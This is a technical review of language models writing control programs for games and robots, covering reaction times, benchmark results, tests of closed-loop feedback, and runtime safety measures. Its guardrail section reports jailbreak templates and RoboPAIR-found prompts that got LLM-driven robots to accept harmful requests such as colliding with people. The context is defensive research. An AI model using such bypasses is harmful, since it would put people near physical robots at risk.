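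If something unexpected appears just before a request, the first action that can respond to it comes $P$ seconds later. If it appears just after a request, the response also has to wait for the next request. With $P$ and $C$ as short as possible, the reaction time is between $L$ and $2L$, or 4.28 to 8.56 seconds here. If a collision is one second away and the dodge takes 0.3 seconds, the dodge has to begin within 0.7 seconds, so this model cannot react in time. A longer queue prevents gaps but delays the reaction further.

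These are best cases, because real reply times vary. Qiu and colleagues actually used six-second chunks and held back any reply that came sooner. A quarter of the replies took longer, and about a quarter contained invalid actions. The queue was empty in 43% of steps.

The limit applies only to events the model cannot predict. In the game Stack, a block slides back and forth in a regular pattern, and the player drops it onto a tower. A hand-written controller completed the 30-layer tower in 14 of 16 simulated games despite a fixed three-second delay.

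### A program that answers in five milliseconds

One of the generated programs plays 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles across a four-by-four board and equal tiles merge. In outline, the program does this at every step:

```
def step(frame, memory):
    seen = read_tiles(frame)            # colours to tile values
    board = reconcile(seen, memory)     # compare with the last move
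    move = choose_move(board, memory)   # up or left if possible
    return press(move), (board, move)
```

`read_tiles` samples a 3×3-pixel patch in each cell and matches its colour to a stored list of tile colours. `reconcile` compares the result with what the last move should have produced, in case the picture is out of date or a cell is unreadable. `choose_move` simulates a move up and a move left and picks the one that merges more tiles. If they tie, it alternates between them. It tries the other directions only if neither move changes the board.

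The function has the form of a policy with memory. It is closed-loop because the program reads the board before choosing each move, and each move adds a new tile in an unpredictable place. The program reached the target of 1,024 points after about 26 seconds and had 3,192 after a minute.

The program's median response time was 5.47 milliseconds, less than 3% of a 200-millisecond step. It reacts more slowly in practice because the harness sends each action at the next step. In one recorded case, the action went out 201 milliseconds after the observation. If an event happens just after a picture is taken, the response could therefore come about 0.4 seconds later, which would still leave time for the dodge that the model could not make.

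The game 2048 does not need that speed, because the board changes only when the player moves. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 91% progress on a 2048 task playing directly through the queue. The program shows how short the computation can be, but faster games are a better test of whether the speed helps.

### Eight one-minute games to learn from

Qiu and colleagues tested the approach on GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 games. Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program, had it play for up to a minute, studied the recorded pictures and logs, and revised the program. Each development run allowed eight such attempts, and the best attempt's score counted as the run's score. The programs averaged 47.80% progress towards the goal and completed 27.8% of the tasks.

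For comparison, the researchers trained a controller with two billion parameters on 395 other browser games. It read the screen and queued actions as it played. In one three-minute game per task, it averaged 30.90% progress and completed 12.7% of the tasks. The programs did better on average in all five categories of game.

This comparison favours the programs, partly because the model that wrote them is much larger than the controller, which matters most in puzzles. The programs' biggest lead was 84 percentage points, in the word game Wordle, but Qwen3.8-27B scored 100% on a Wordle task when it played directly.

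The scoring also favours the development runs, because the best of eight attempts usually beats a single attempt even if nothing has been learned. If the controller is also scored on the best of four games per task, its average rises from 30.90% to 44.57%. A typical development run still scores slightly higher, at 47.80%, with at most eight minutes of play compared with the controller's twelve, but the gap shrinks from about 17 points to about 3.

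A closer comparison used Qwen3.8-27B on both sides, on 31 tasks:

| How Qwen3.8-27B was used | Mean progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Playing directly, six-second chunks | 26.46% | 11.3% |
| Writing programs, starting from recorded play | 32.30% | 14.5% |
| Writing programs, starting from one screenshot | 32.26% | 11.3% |

The gap of 5.84 percentage points between the first two rows has a 95% interval from −1.60 to 13.15, so it could be zero. For programs that started from one screenshot, the interval barely excludes zero, and these programs completed no more tasks than the direct player. The best-of-eight scoring also applies here. When the direct player kept the best of four games per task, it averaged 36.89%, more than a typical development run. The result is therefore weak evidence that this model plays better by writing programs. Qiu and colleagues did not replay the chosen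 programs in new games, so the programs' reliability is also unknown.

The small controller beat the programs in five games. It won by 19 percentage points in Tetris and by 22 in World's Hardest Game 2, which is about dodging moving obstacles. Speed did not determine which approach won, because a fast program can still misread the screen or follow a poor rule.

One developer had a language model write programs to play Snake, with the goal of eating six apples without crashing. The first four programs estimated the snake's motion from changes in the pixels and ate at most two apples. The model then inspected another developer's program and rewrote its own to keep a map of the grid and search for the shortest path to the apple. The next version ate all six. Changing what the program remembered helped more than adjusting the old rule's safety margins had.

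However, sharing work did not help on average. Four developers who reviewed one another's programs halfway through reached 59.82% with their best program per task, while four who worked separately reached 65.21%.

### Programs for long manipulation problems

Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, gave their programs the exact position and shape of every object at each step, so the programs didn't have to read a screen. The problems are still hard because a robot may have to move one object to reach another, and whether that works depends on the exact shapes and on where its arm can go.

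The study covers 28 simulated environments. A coding agent could experiment in the simulator on a $20 budget, without seeing its source code. The researchers then froze the agent's program and ran it on 100 new instances, repeating the process five times for each environment. Sixteen environments came with hand-engineered planners, which averaged 47% success. On the same 16, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 95%, those by Claude Opus 5 82%, and those by GPT-5.6 Sol 56%.

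Practice mattered here too. Claude Opus 5 averaged 74% over all 28 environments as a coding agent, but only about 7% when it wrote a single program without running it, even though it could read the source code. This gap somewhat overstates the value of practice, because the model wrote the single programs with its extended reasoning turned off.

In one environment, the robot has to fetch a block that is partly obstructed, and sometimes a distant table holds a free block. One agent added a rule to its program to go to the distant table after failed attempts, and success rose from 15% to 56%. The agent's final program could change its plan during a run, but only to the one alternative the agent had written. It solved all 80 instances with a free block but only 3 of the 20 without one.

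Frozen programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.3 milliseconds of computation per action, and those written by Claude Opus 5 averaged 11.7 milliseconds, on 15 environments that both could solve. The programs took 0.5 and 2.1 seconds per instance, respectively, while the planners took about 29 seconds.

The weakest results came from three-dimensional tasks that depend on friction and contact, where even GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 65% success. They succeeded 14% of the time at a task that requires scooping and pouring many small objects, and 3% at one of the sweeping tasks. Several programs failed for the simpler reason that they relied on an inferred rule for sorting cubes into bins, which worked with four cubes but never with twenty.

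Results varied a great deal between development runs. Claude Opus 5's five programs for placing cubes on a shelf ranged from 0% to 100%.

### One shared library for 42 tasks

*Embodied Turing Machines* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen code on the 42 two-armed tasks of RoboDojo, the benchmark used to test HexaShell. Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote a shared library of about 66,000 lines, including a short program for each of 40 tasks. At test time the code uses camera images and joint readings, with no vision model. It succeeded in 70.24% of episodes, compared with 22.48% for GPT-6 Astra choosing each movement itself and 31.38% for the best earlier entry on the leaderboard.

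The code did best on tasks that depend on memory, scoring 89.9%. In one of these tasks, the robot covers three coloured cubes with cups and later has to uncover them in a given order. The program stores the colour under each cup in a variable, so it can still locate each cube when the cubes are out of sight.

The program makes a median of 352 decisions per episode, but in most of them it only passes on an action it has already planned. About 25 times per episode, it measures the scene or plans a new segment. It checks where the object is and whether the gripper holds it before and after a grasp, so it gets much more feedback than a program that senses the scene only once, but it does not correct every movement as it happens.

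Better measurements of the scene would help more than faster ones. The same programs succeeded in 63% of episodes when they measured the scene themselves and in 83% when the simulator gave them the exact state. Hu and colleagues attribute 62% of the failures to errors in perception and contact, such as mistaking a dartboard for a headset or losing hold of a shirt. Most of the rest came from missing retries and from numbers that worked only in the cases the code was written for.

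All these results come from simulation, and the code relies on camera settings, robot shapes and object sizes published with the benchmark. On a real robot, people would have to measure those values. In the tasks that test generalization, the code succeeded in 77.3% of standard scenes but in 54.1% of scenes with new objects, different rooms and added clutter.

### Programs written from the simulator's source code

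In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra read the code that defines an environment, including how actions change it and what earns a reward. The model wrote, tested and revised a program. The finished program received only the observations a trained network would get. The main experiment covered 16 tasks in which the model could run its programs, including StarCraft battles, grid mazes and a two-legged walker.

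The programs beat standard reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error without a model of the environment, on 15 of the 16 tasks. They often needed far less experience. In a maze with a locked door, the coding agent reached 80% success after 1,789 steps, while DreamerV3, which learns its own model of the environment, needed 400,000.

Such programs can use memory to choose actions. One StarCraft program, for example, stores the time of each Stalker's last shot and uses it to decide when the Stalker should retreat. Stalkers shoot from a distance, and their opponents, Zealots, have to come close to attack. A Stalker normally retreats if the nearest Zealot is within 2.8 units, but for a few steps after firing it retreats at any distance below 5.7 units. The Stalker therefore alternates between shooting and backing away as the battle changes.

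Reading the source code helped the agent less than the paper's title implies. When the agent couldn't read the code, it did worse on eight of the 16 tasks, better on three and equally well on five. It could usually learn enough by running its programs.

The programs were weaker in a second set of tasks, where the agent had recorded data but could not run anything before the final test. On simulated walking and running they averaged 59.9 points, compared with 80.6 for the best trained network. On tasks for a many-jointed robot hand they averaged 17.4, compared with 34.8 for a network that imitated the recordings. The inability to test programs beforehand may explain part of the gap, but DreamerV3 also beat the programs on both versions of the two-legged walker, where the agent could test them. Balance and fine coordination therefore seem hard to write as explicit rules.

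### When a model in the loop does better

An online model has the clearest advantage on a new task with no chance to practise, where Kuroki and colleagues' online model beat the first drafts of programs by a wide margin. It can also start at once, whereas developing a program takes time. Hu and colleagues' agents, starting from their finished library, needed up to 15 hours to reach an average of 47% on four new tasks. Li and colleagues' Agent as Policy, which keeps a coding agent online on real robot arms, started without experience of the tasks and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight configurations.

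A frozen program can also fail when its inputs change, because it cannot revise its own code. Zhang and colleagues developed programs for four grid mazes in which the agent sees a seven-by-seven square of cells. When the view was changed to five by five cells or to the whole maze, those programs succeeded in between 0% and 11% of episodes, because their code was written for the old format. The coding agent then revised each program once without running it, and success returned to at least 98.7%.

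Not every such repair worked. In a StarCraft battle of eight units against nine, reducing the units' sight range from nine to five lowered the program's win rate from 85% to 4%, and the rate was 2% after the code was revised. A network trained for the shorter range won 95% of the time.

Keeping a model in the loop also has an advantage when the program has no prepared responses left. Among the episodes Hu and colleagues examined in which something had gone wrong, the code tried another method in 34%, and about a third of those attempts saved the episode. In another 37%, the code detected the problem but had no other method to try. A language model could then look at the scene and suggest one, but Hu and colleagues did not test this combination.

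HexaShell's results give some idea of what the model can add. With general functions alone, HexaShell roughly matched the frozen library on RoboDojo, and with written guidance it reached 85.0%. The comparison is rough because the tests used different episodes and HexaShell had a vision model. Still, it suggests that a frozen program's large lead over GPT-6 Astra in the simplest harness is due more to that harness than to keeping a model in the loop.

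The program regains the advantage when a task is long, repetitive or quick to change. Li and colleagues report that one system's frozen program completed the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes many similar moves, in a median of 16.7 minutes. Neither of the two online agents in the comparison finished within two hours.

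## Testing whether a program is a plan or a controller

A frozen program can succeed in nearly every trial without correcting anything during a run. In most of the trials described so far, objects moved only when the robot moved them, so a program that observed the scene once could score as well as one that kept observing it. A tester can distinguish the two by reading the code and then running four tests that change the scene or the sensor readings.

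### Reading the code

The tester marks every line that takes a sensor reading and every line that commands an action. For each action, they trace which readings can affect it, either by setting a value it uses, such as a target position, or by deciding a condition in an `if` or a `while`. If an action can depend on a reading taken after an earlier action, the program has feedback about whatever that reading measures. If no action can depend on such a reading, the program is a fixed sequence or a sense-once program, even if it takes many readings.

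Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Encore*, had coding agents write robot programs with and without human demonstrations, and published two of the finished programs in full. The task for both was to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet. In outline, the program written without demonstrations works like this, with R for a reading and A for an action:

```
handles = find_handles(photo())             # R1: camera
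for handle in [middle, top]:
    goto(in_front_of(handle))               # A1, then R2: arm position
    close_gripper()                         # A2
    if held():                              # R3: finger width and effort
        for step in range(8):
            goto(arm_position() + outward)  # R2 again, then A3
            if not held():                  # R3 again
                break
log(find_handles(photo()))                  # R4: camera, for the log only
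```

The function `goto`, which the agent wrote itself, moves the arm, reads where the arm ended up and can move again to remove the error. `held` checks the fingers after each pull, and the program stops pulling if they have lost the handle. The program therefore has feedback about the arm and the grip, but it senses the handles only once. It takes the last photograph after all the actions and only logs the result. If someone pushed the cabinet back 5 cm after the first photograph, the fingers would close on air. The program would detect the empty grip but would not look for the handle again.

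This program failed all 50 test episodes. The agent had found no way to grip the bottom handle, so the program opens only the other two drawers. The program written with three demonstrations photographs the cabinet again after pulling and pulls a second time if the drawer has come out less than 12 cm. It succeeded in all 50 episodes, but the code does not show whether the robot ever needed the second pull.

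A program can also use feedback about positions while following a fixed plan. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a robot program for the Tower of Hanoi that makes 15 moves in a fixed order. The program reads the positions of the cubes and containers at every control step, and starts the next move only after checking the last placement. It can adjust if someone nudges a cube, but it cannot change the order of moves if someone rearranges the stacks halfway through.

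### Four tests

Reading the code shows what a program can respond to. The tests show whether the response works:

| Test | Fixed sequence | Sense-once program | Closed-loop program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: put the objects in different places before each run | Success falls | Success holds | Success holds |
| Move: shift an object after the first reading | Success falls | Success falls | Success holds, if the program keeps reading that object's position |
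| Freeze: same shift, but repeat the first reading for the rest of the run | Same as in the move test | Same as in the move test | Success falls to the sense-once level |
| Delay: same shift, but supply old readings | Same as in the move test | Same as in the move test | Success falls as the delay grows |

The start test needs changes larger than the gripper's tolerance; otherwise even a fixed sequence will pass. The other three tests have more pitfalls, which researchers have documented mostly with trained networks.

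For the move test, the runs with and without the shift should be identical until the shift. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this by replaying the same actions in both runs until the gripper neared an object, then changing one thing in one run, such as the target's position or the camera angle. Across 8,000 pairs of runs, the success rates of fourteen trained networks fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Giving the networks new observations more often did not remove the loss.

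The new position may also be harder in itself. In *VLALagBench* (2026), three networks scored about 97% on the standard layouts of a benchmark. When the target started elsewhere and hardly moved, they scored 93.5%, 74.0% and 56.0% on one of the tasks. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) therefore adds a third run, in which the same change is present from the start. The difference between this run and the one with the mid-run change is the effect of timing alone. Changes in what the robot sees, such as lighting, lowered scores by 5.4 points less when they came in the middle of a motion than when they were present from the start.

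A policy that fails the move test may still be sensing but responding too late or in the wrong way. In *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026), a version of the network π0 fell from 83.2% to 9.5% when the target shifted 5 cm during the run, even though such networks keep receiving new camera pictures. A network built to react faster fell from 89.4% to 51.5%.

The freeze test helps to distinguish a plan from a controller. The harness saves the first reading and returns it on every later call. *WasserMan* (2026) applied this test to networks that turn a valve and open a hatch under water. It froze the camera picture but kept the readings of the robot's own position live. The networks never succeeded with the frozen picture, so they depended on current pictures. A robot with two cameras may succeed using only one, so *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) froze one camera at a time, either from the start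 or after the gripper had closed.

A tester can compare a program's actions, as well as its success, with and without freezing its readings at the first one. If the simulator repeats runs exactly and the program sends the same actions both times, the later readings had no effect on that run. The comparison should include a run in which an object is moved after the first reading, because in a still scene the later readings may equal the first.

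For the delay test, the harness stores timestamped readings and returns the one from, say, half a second ago. *RobustRLlib* (2026) returns the starting observation for the first half-second. *Homeward* (2026) distinguishes this delay from one in which the robot stands still while its policy computes. Standing still makes the task take longer, whereas old readings can send the arm to the wrong place.

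Passing a test with delayed observations is weak evidence if nothing in the scene moves. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) gave a language model outdated positions of a block and had it plan a pick-and-place task. All 15 episodes succeeded, but the block was at rest, the plan used a single reading, and the delay never exceeded half a second because the simulator had stored no older data. A delay can also have little effect on its own but a large effect in combination with another problem. In *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026), a 400-millisecond delay lowered a network's success rate from 97% to 92% with the usual camera view, but from 57% to 6% with the camera turned by 60 degrees.

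### An invented comparison

The programs and numbers in this example are invented. Two programs pick up a cup in a simulator. One takes a single photograph and then reaches for the cup. The other takes a new photograph after every 2 cm of its approach and corrects its aim. The gripper tolerates an error of about 2 cm. Each program gets 30 trials per condition, and the table shows successes with 95% intervals.

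| Condition | Looks once | Keeps looking |
|---|---|---|
| Cup starts in varied places | 27 (74–97%) | 26 (70–95%) |
| Cup starts 8 cm further right | 26 (70–95%) | 27 (74–97%) |
| Cup moves 8 cm right after the first photograph | 4 (5–30%) | 22 (56–86%) |
| Same move, first photograph repeated | 4 (5–30%) | 4 (5–30%) |
| Same move, photographs 2 seconds old | 4 (5–30%) | 12 (25–58%) |

These are Wilson intervals. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

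$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

From varied starts, the program that keeps looking succeeded in one fewer trial than the other. The interval for the difference runs from 21 percentage points worse to 14 better, so this test does not show which program is better. When the cup moved, the program that keeps looking did 60 points better, with an interval from 36 to 75, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

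Both programs do well when the cup starts 8 cm further right, so the new position is not simply harder to reach. Repeating the first photograph removes the whole advantage, so the advantage must come from the later photographs. The program does 33 points worse with old photographs, but the interval runs from 8 to 53, so 30 trials give only a rough idea of how much delay the program can tolerate.

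The program that looks once succeeded in four trials even though it cannot follow the cup. According to the log in this example, the cup hit a bowl in those trials and stopped after 1 cm, which is within the gripper's tolerance. A tester who had not recorded how far the cup actually moved might have concluded that the program used some feedback.

The results indicate that one program corrects its reach when the cup moves during the approach and the other does not. They don't show what either would do if the cup slipped out of the gripper, since neither program encountered that.

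### Finding the level that responds

A robot may pass the move test because of a primitive or a language model in the loop. For example, ARCHITECT's guarded move stops on contact, so it would set the pasta box down gently on a raised shelf even if every camera were frozen.

To test whether the primitives are supplying the feedback, the tester can freeze the readings that the program receives and leave the sensors inside the primitives live. If the robot still adapts to changes, a primitive is responding to them. The tester can also hand-write a fixed sequence of calls to the same primitives. If that sequence handles changes equally well, the generated code has added no useful feedback. Only functions that the harness supplies count as primitives, so the `goto` that Kang and colleagues' agent wrote is part of the program.

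The tester can cut the connection to the language model during the run, which also exposes hidden calls like the one inside `parse_obj` in *Code as Policies*. If this crashes the program, the tester can instead replay the model's replies from an undisturbed run. If the robot then no longer adjusts to a moved object, the adjustment depended on new replies from the model.

What the test measures also depends on when the object moves. In Ge and colleagues' system, moving an object between two tool calls tests the model's response, while moving it during a call tests the tool's response first. The same distinction applies to the programs in CaP-X, where, as Fu and colleagues note, a single primitive may run many control updates internally.

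Published comparisons usually isolate at most one level. Naouali and colleagues, for example, varied the model's feedback but not the program's. Kuroki and colleagues did not separate the effect of the generated program on the Unitree G1 humanoid from that of SONIC, the controller beneath it.

### What common benchmarks leave open

LIBERO-PRO makes all its changes before the run starts, so it tests whether a program can handle a different starting scene. Kang and colleagues' frozen programs succeeded in 2,889 of 3,000 such episodes (96.3%). This is strong evidence that the programs measure the scene, but a program that measured it only once, at the start, could do equally well.

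Success from a fresh start is also weak evidence that a program can recover from errors. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies from situations in which a run had already gone off course, and found that scores from normal starts did not determine how well the policies recovered. Even research on "closed-loop" planning may leave out moving scenes. Wang and colleagues excluded them from their study of language models as high-level planners because moving scenes favour frequent replanning and would have obscured the reasoning errors they wanted to measure.

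*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen programs on robots with hidden faults, such as a miscalibrated arm or worn gripper pads. The programs kept working under most faults but not when the camera had moved. Like the tilted track in the cart example, these faults were present from the start, and nothing in the scene changed after the first reading. A program that measures its own errors can correct for them, but so can a primitive.

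Counting branches is even weaker evidence. Revision added many branches to Kuroki and colleagues' programs, but some of the new conditions may test the first reading again, and others may never be true. *OpenRUA* reports a more relevant count. In 50.13% of episodes, its agents wrote programs that use sensor feedback to adjust or stop a motion. This shows only that the code included feedback. The agent was also watching and could step in between programs.

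Kuroki and colleagues' experiment with fewer sensors also doesn't show whether a program uses a sensor during the run, because the agent wrote new programs for each set of sensors. A program that senses only once would also get worse if that one reading became less informative. To test for use during the run, the tester has to keep the code unchanged and freeze the sensor's reading.

### Programs disturbed during a run

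*DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, in which the simulated scene was disturbed while each of 30 frozen programs from Encore was running. The programs succeeded in all 90 trials without disturbances and in 470 of 801 (58.7%) with them. The last column shows results with a recovery system that watches the run and steps in, under the same limit on robot steps.

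| Disturbance | Trials | Programs alone | With added recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moves 6–10 cm | 90 | 32 | 56 |
| Held object returns to its starting place | 90 | 24 | 58 |
| Held object slips | 90 | 38 | 70 |
| Target object changes orientation | 81 | 26 | 47 |
| Destination moves 12 cm while the robot carries the object | 90 | 49 | 77 |
| Object nearest the gripper tips over | 90 | 43 | 55 |
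| Object nearest the gripper drifts up to 6 cm | 90 | 85 | 85 |
| Arm joints jolt | 90 | 83 | 84 |
| A more distant object gets a push | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The moved-target trials are closest to the move test, and the programs succeeded in 36% of them. This is well below their 100% in still scenes, but programs that sense only once should have failed almost every time. Some of the 32 successes probably come from programs that looked again or retried a failed grasp. Others may come from sense-once programs, because the move was due at step 30 whether or not the program had already looked, and the simulator rejected moves that would have caused a collision.

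Across all types, a disturbance occurred in only 631 of the 801 trials. If the programs succeeded in the other 170, as they did without disturbances, their success rate in the trials with a disturbance was about 48%. Some disturbances required no response. Pushing a distant object left most tasks unaffected, so the perfect score in the last row is not evidence of feedback. The arm's own position control probably dealt with many of the jolts.

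The size of a shift matters too. The programs alone succeeded in 79 of 90 trials when the destination moved 6 cm, compared with 49 when it moved 12 cm. After the smaller shift, many objects probably still landed in an acceptable place. Yi and colleagues left the 6 cm trials out of their main total.

The recovery system shows what many of the programs lacked. After a grasp, it compares how far the object and the gripper have moved:

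$$e = \lVert (c_t - c_{\text{ref}}) - (p_t - p_{\text{ref}}) \rVert$$

Here $c$ is the object's position, $p$ is the gripper's, and "ref" marks the values stored for that grasp. If the gripper has risen 10 cm and the object 1 cm, $e$ is 9 cm. This exceeds the 3.5 cm limit, so the system rejects the grasp. It can then replay the program's recorded grasp, shifted to the object's new position. Reusing recorded motions, without any new grasping skills, raised successes from 470 to 590. Many of the programs could therefore already make the right motion and needed only a later measurement of the object's position to aim it.

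Other grasping skills brought the total to 622. Letting a language model write corrective code after the program had ended brought it to 656, but this took up to 400 extra steps and lengthened the average episode from 4.7 to 19.6 seconds. But when the destination moved only 6 cm, the added recovery lowered successes from 79 to 67, presumably because it interfered with placements that would have worked.

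The other direct evidence comes from the disturbed trials in *VoxPoser* and *ReKep*, and there is much less of it. Yi and colleagues worked only in simulation, with programs from a single system and cases they had also used during development. They ran no trials with the target starting in its shifted position.

Nobody seems to have published a freeze or delay test on frozen generated programs. Most of the frozen programs of 2026 lack even a move test. *ACE-CaP-0* states that observations during a run can change the values its programs compute, but this is also true of a program that takes only one observation.

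## Checking a program before it runs and stopping it while it runs

A closed-loop program can follow a cup that someone has moved, but it is harder to review than a fixed sequence. A reviewer can read a list of ten actions and know every command the robot will receive, whereas a program with branches produces a different list for each combination of readings. Twenty independent yes-or-no branches allow $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ paths, and reviewing each for one second would take twelve days without a break. The loop that drives right until a detector reports an apple has no fixed length, so nobody can list all its paths.

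Still, code is easier to inspect than a neural network's weights. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, studied 174 controllers that a language model had written for a simulated steel mill, which rolls a hot slab thinner in up to 25 passes. The best controller's code shows that it slows the rolls when the force exceeds 70% of the limit, and that one of its branches can never run. An engineer can change the 70% directly, whereas a trained network has no such line to edit. To avoid reading all 174 controllers by hand, the researchers automated the audit, which took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

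### Before the robot moves

The simplest measure is to restrict what the program may call. Liang and colleagues blocked imports and calls to `exec`. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, 2025) has the model write in a small language made for robot skills. A compiler rejects faulty programs and returns the errors for the model to fix. Restrictions like these catch invented functions and forbidden operations, but they miss harm that permitted functions can do, such as when a function that can put a plate on a shelf is used to push one off.

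*Static checks* examine the code without running it. Siboni and colleagues used 29 of them, including ones for possible division by zero and for paths that return no action. Such checks can find faults on paths that no test reaches, but they can't show whether an action makes sense. In their study, programs with more warnings scored slightly better on average, because the better programs were longer and so drew more warnings.

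The dry runs that Gao and colleagues built into HexaShell catch unreachable poses and paths that pass too close to a measured object. They miss unmeasured objects and anything that moves between the dry run and the real motion.

HexaShell also runs its code in a *sandbox*, which blocks the program's access to the network, the simulator and protected files. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) lists five kinds of harm that a coding agent with a robot arm can cause: injury, property damage, hazardous physical or chemical states, prohibited content and a compromised computer. A sandbox mainly helps prevent the last of these. It cannot contain a physical action, as *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) points out.

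### While the robot moves

Force and speed limits work whatever the program contains, provided the program can't change them. On Talwar and colleagues' robot platform, every motion request passes through one service, whether it comes from a ready-made tool or the model's own code. The service moves any target outside a permitted box back into it, and caps the speed and the gripper's force. Fan and colleagues monitor force throughout each motion and stop the arm at first contact, unless the program has requested a mode that tolerates load. These limits catch wildly wrong targets and unexpected collisions, but not slow, gentle mistakes inside the box, such as pouring water over a laptop.

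A harness can also steer a robot around obstacles instead of stopping it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes one that plans a route in advance and replans it if something blocks the way. Adding these functions to the agent raised collision avoidance by 57.5 percentage points and task success by 31.2 points.

Time limits end loops that would otherwise run forever, but ending a program does not always stop the robot. The apple program never resets the robot's speed, so if the harness ends the program, the robot may keep driving right unless the harness also sends a stop command. A time limit also does not prevent harm that happens before the limit is reached.

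A *runtime monitor* checks a program's actions and readings against a set of rules while the program runs. *LabGuard* (2026), for example, turns written laboratory rules, such as which chemicals must not come into contact, into monitors. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that uses three kinds of condition. A *guard* must hold before a particular action, an *invariant* must hold throughout, and an *abort condition* must never become true. SafeGate evaluates them before and after each action. If one is violated, it halts the robot and rejects every later action, so the planner can't override the halt. It can still miss a violation in the middle of an action that lasts, say, ten seconds.

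*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), which deals with software agents, points out that a separate monitor runs before every action of the kinds it covers, while a test inside the program runs only where the model placed it. But a monitor watching a run can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation shows up at a definite moment. This is a result by Schneider that *VIGIL* (2026) builds on. "Never enter the kitchen" is a safety property, but "Deliver the cup eventually" isn't, because at any given moment the robot might still deliver it.

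An emergency stop is the last resort. It can deal with hazards that nobody wrote a rule for, but someone or something has to notice the hazard first. If a gripper moves at one metre per second and a person takes half a second to press the button, the gripper travels 50 cm before it starts to brake. Stopping can also be the wrong response, for example when the robot is holding a pan over a flame.

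### Checking a plan against temporal-logic rules

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for rules about what must happen always, next or eventually. With $G$ for "always" and $\neg$ for "not", the rule that a robot must never enter region 3 is

$$G\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 3})$$

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that uses such rules. A designer first writes general rules in plain words, such as not to harm anyone. During the task, a language model receives these rules and the robot's current map of regions, objects and people. It then writes temporal-logic formulas that apply the rules to that map. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't use them to manipulate it.

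Ordinary software then turns the formulas into an *automaton*, a graph of states with arrows for the robot's possible actions. The software follows the arrows for each action in the proposed plan. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies the formulas.

Ravichandran and colleagues tried seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person, in ten wordings and three simulated settings. Some attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that searches for prompts that get past a model's safety training. The table shows how often the attack succeeded for harmful requests.

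| Request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks (completed) | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, asked directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, in a template designed to bypass refusals | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Harmful, prompt found by RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Harmful, RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR's prompts succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

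Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures come from formulas that are missing or wrong. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing formulas, and 12.8% of the time when it didn't. The method also needs an accurate map, and the researchers note that this kind of logic may not suit hazards that depend on how the robot moves.

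Obi and colleagues, who developed SafeGate, got much worse results for RoboGuard in their own benchmark. RoboGuard accepted 39 of 100 unsafe commands and 62 of 83 safe ones, while SafeGate accepted none of the unsafe commands and 77 of the safe ones. The benchmark tests commands rather than finished plans, and SafeGate, unlike RoboGuard, can ask for missing information, such as what is in a bottle it has to bring to someone. Still, the results suggest that RoboGuard's low failure rates apply mainly to hazards that its rules and map describe.

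RoboGuard checks a finite list of actions, but a program with a loop has no single list to check. RoboGuard checks again whenever the map changes. In one test, the planner had instructions to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a formula that blocked the approach. Rechecking suits a robot that keeps consulting a model as it runs better than one that runs a fixed program.

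### Verifying the program itself

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, check the branches and loops too. They had GPT-4o-mini write Python programs for a wheeled outdoor robot, including one for turning right at an intersection. The rule was that whenever the robot detects a pedestrian, its next action must not be to drive:

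$$G(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow X\,\neg\,\text{drive})$$

Here $X$ means "at the next step". One of the generated programs had a fault like the one in this simplified version:

```
if pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
velocity_publisher()              # drive
```

The program stops for a pedestrian and then drives without looking again. The researchers' software converts the program into an automaton and combines it with every possible sequence of sensor readings. A *model checker* then searches all the resulting situations for a violation. It found a case in which another pedestrian arrives after the stop. Replacing `if` with `while` in the simplified version fixes the fault, because the robot then looks again before driving.

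The model checker examines each combination of program line and sensor reading only once, even if several paths lead to it, because the same things can happen next whichever path was taken. Twenty branches that test one yes-or-no sensor give about forty combinations to examine, instead of a million paths. Loops don't need a fixed length, because they return to combinations the checker has already examined. This helps less as the rule involves more sensors, since twenty yes-or-no sensors alone have 1,048,576 combinations of readings.

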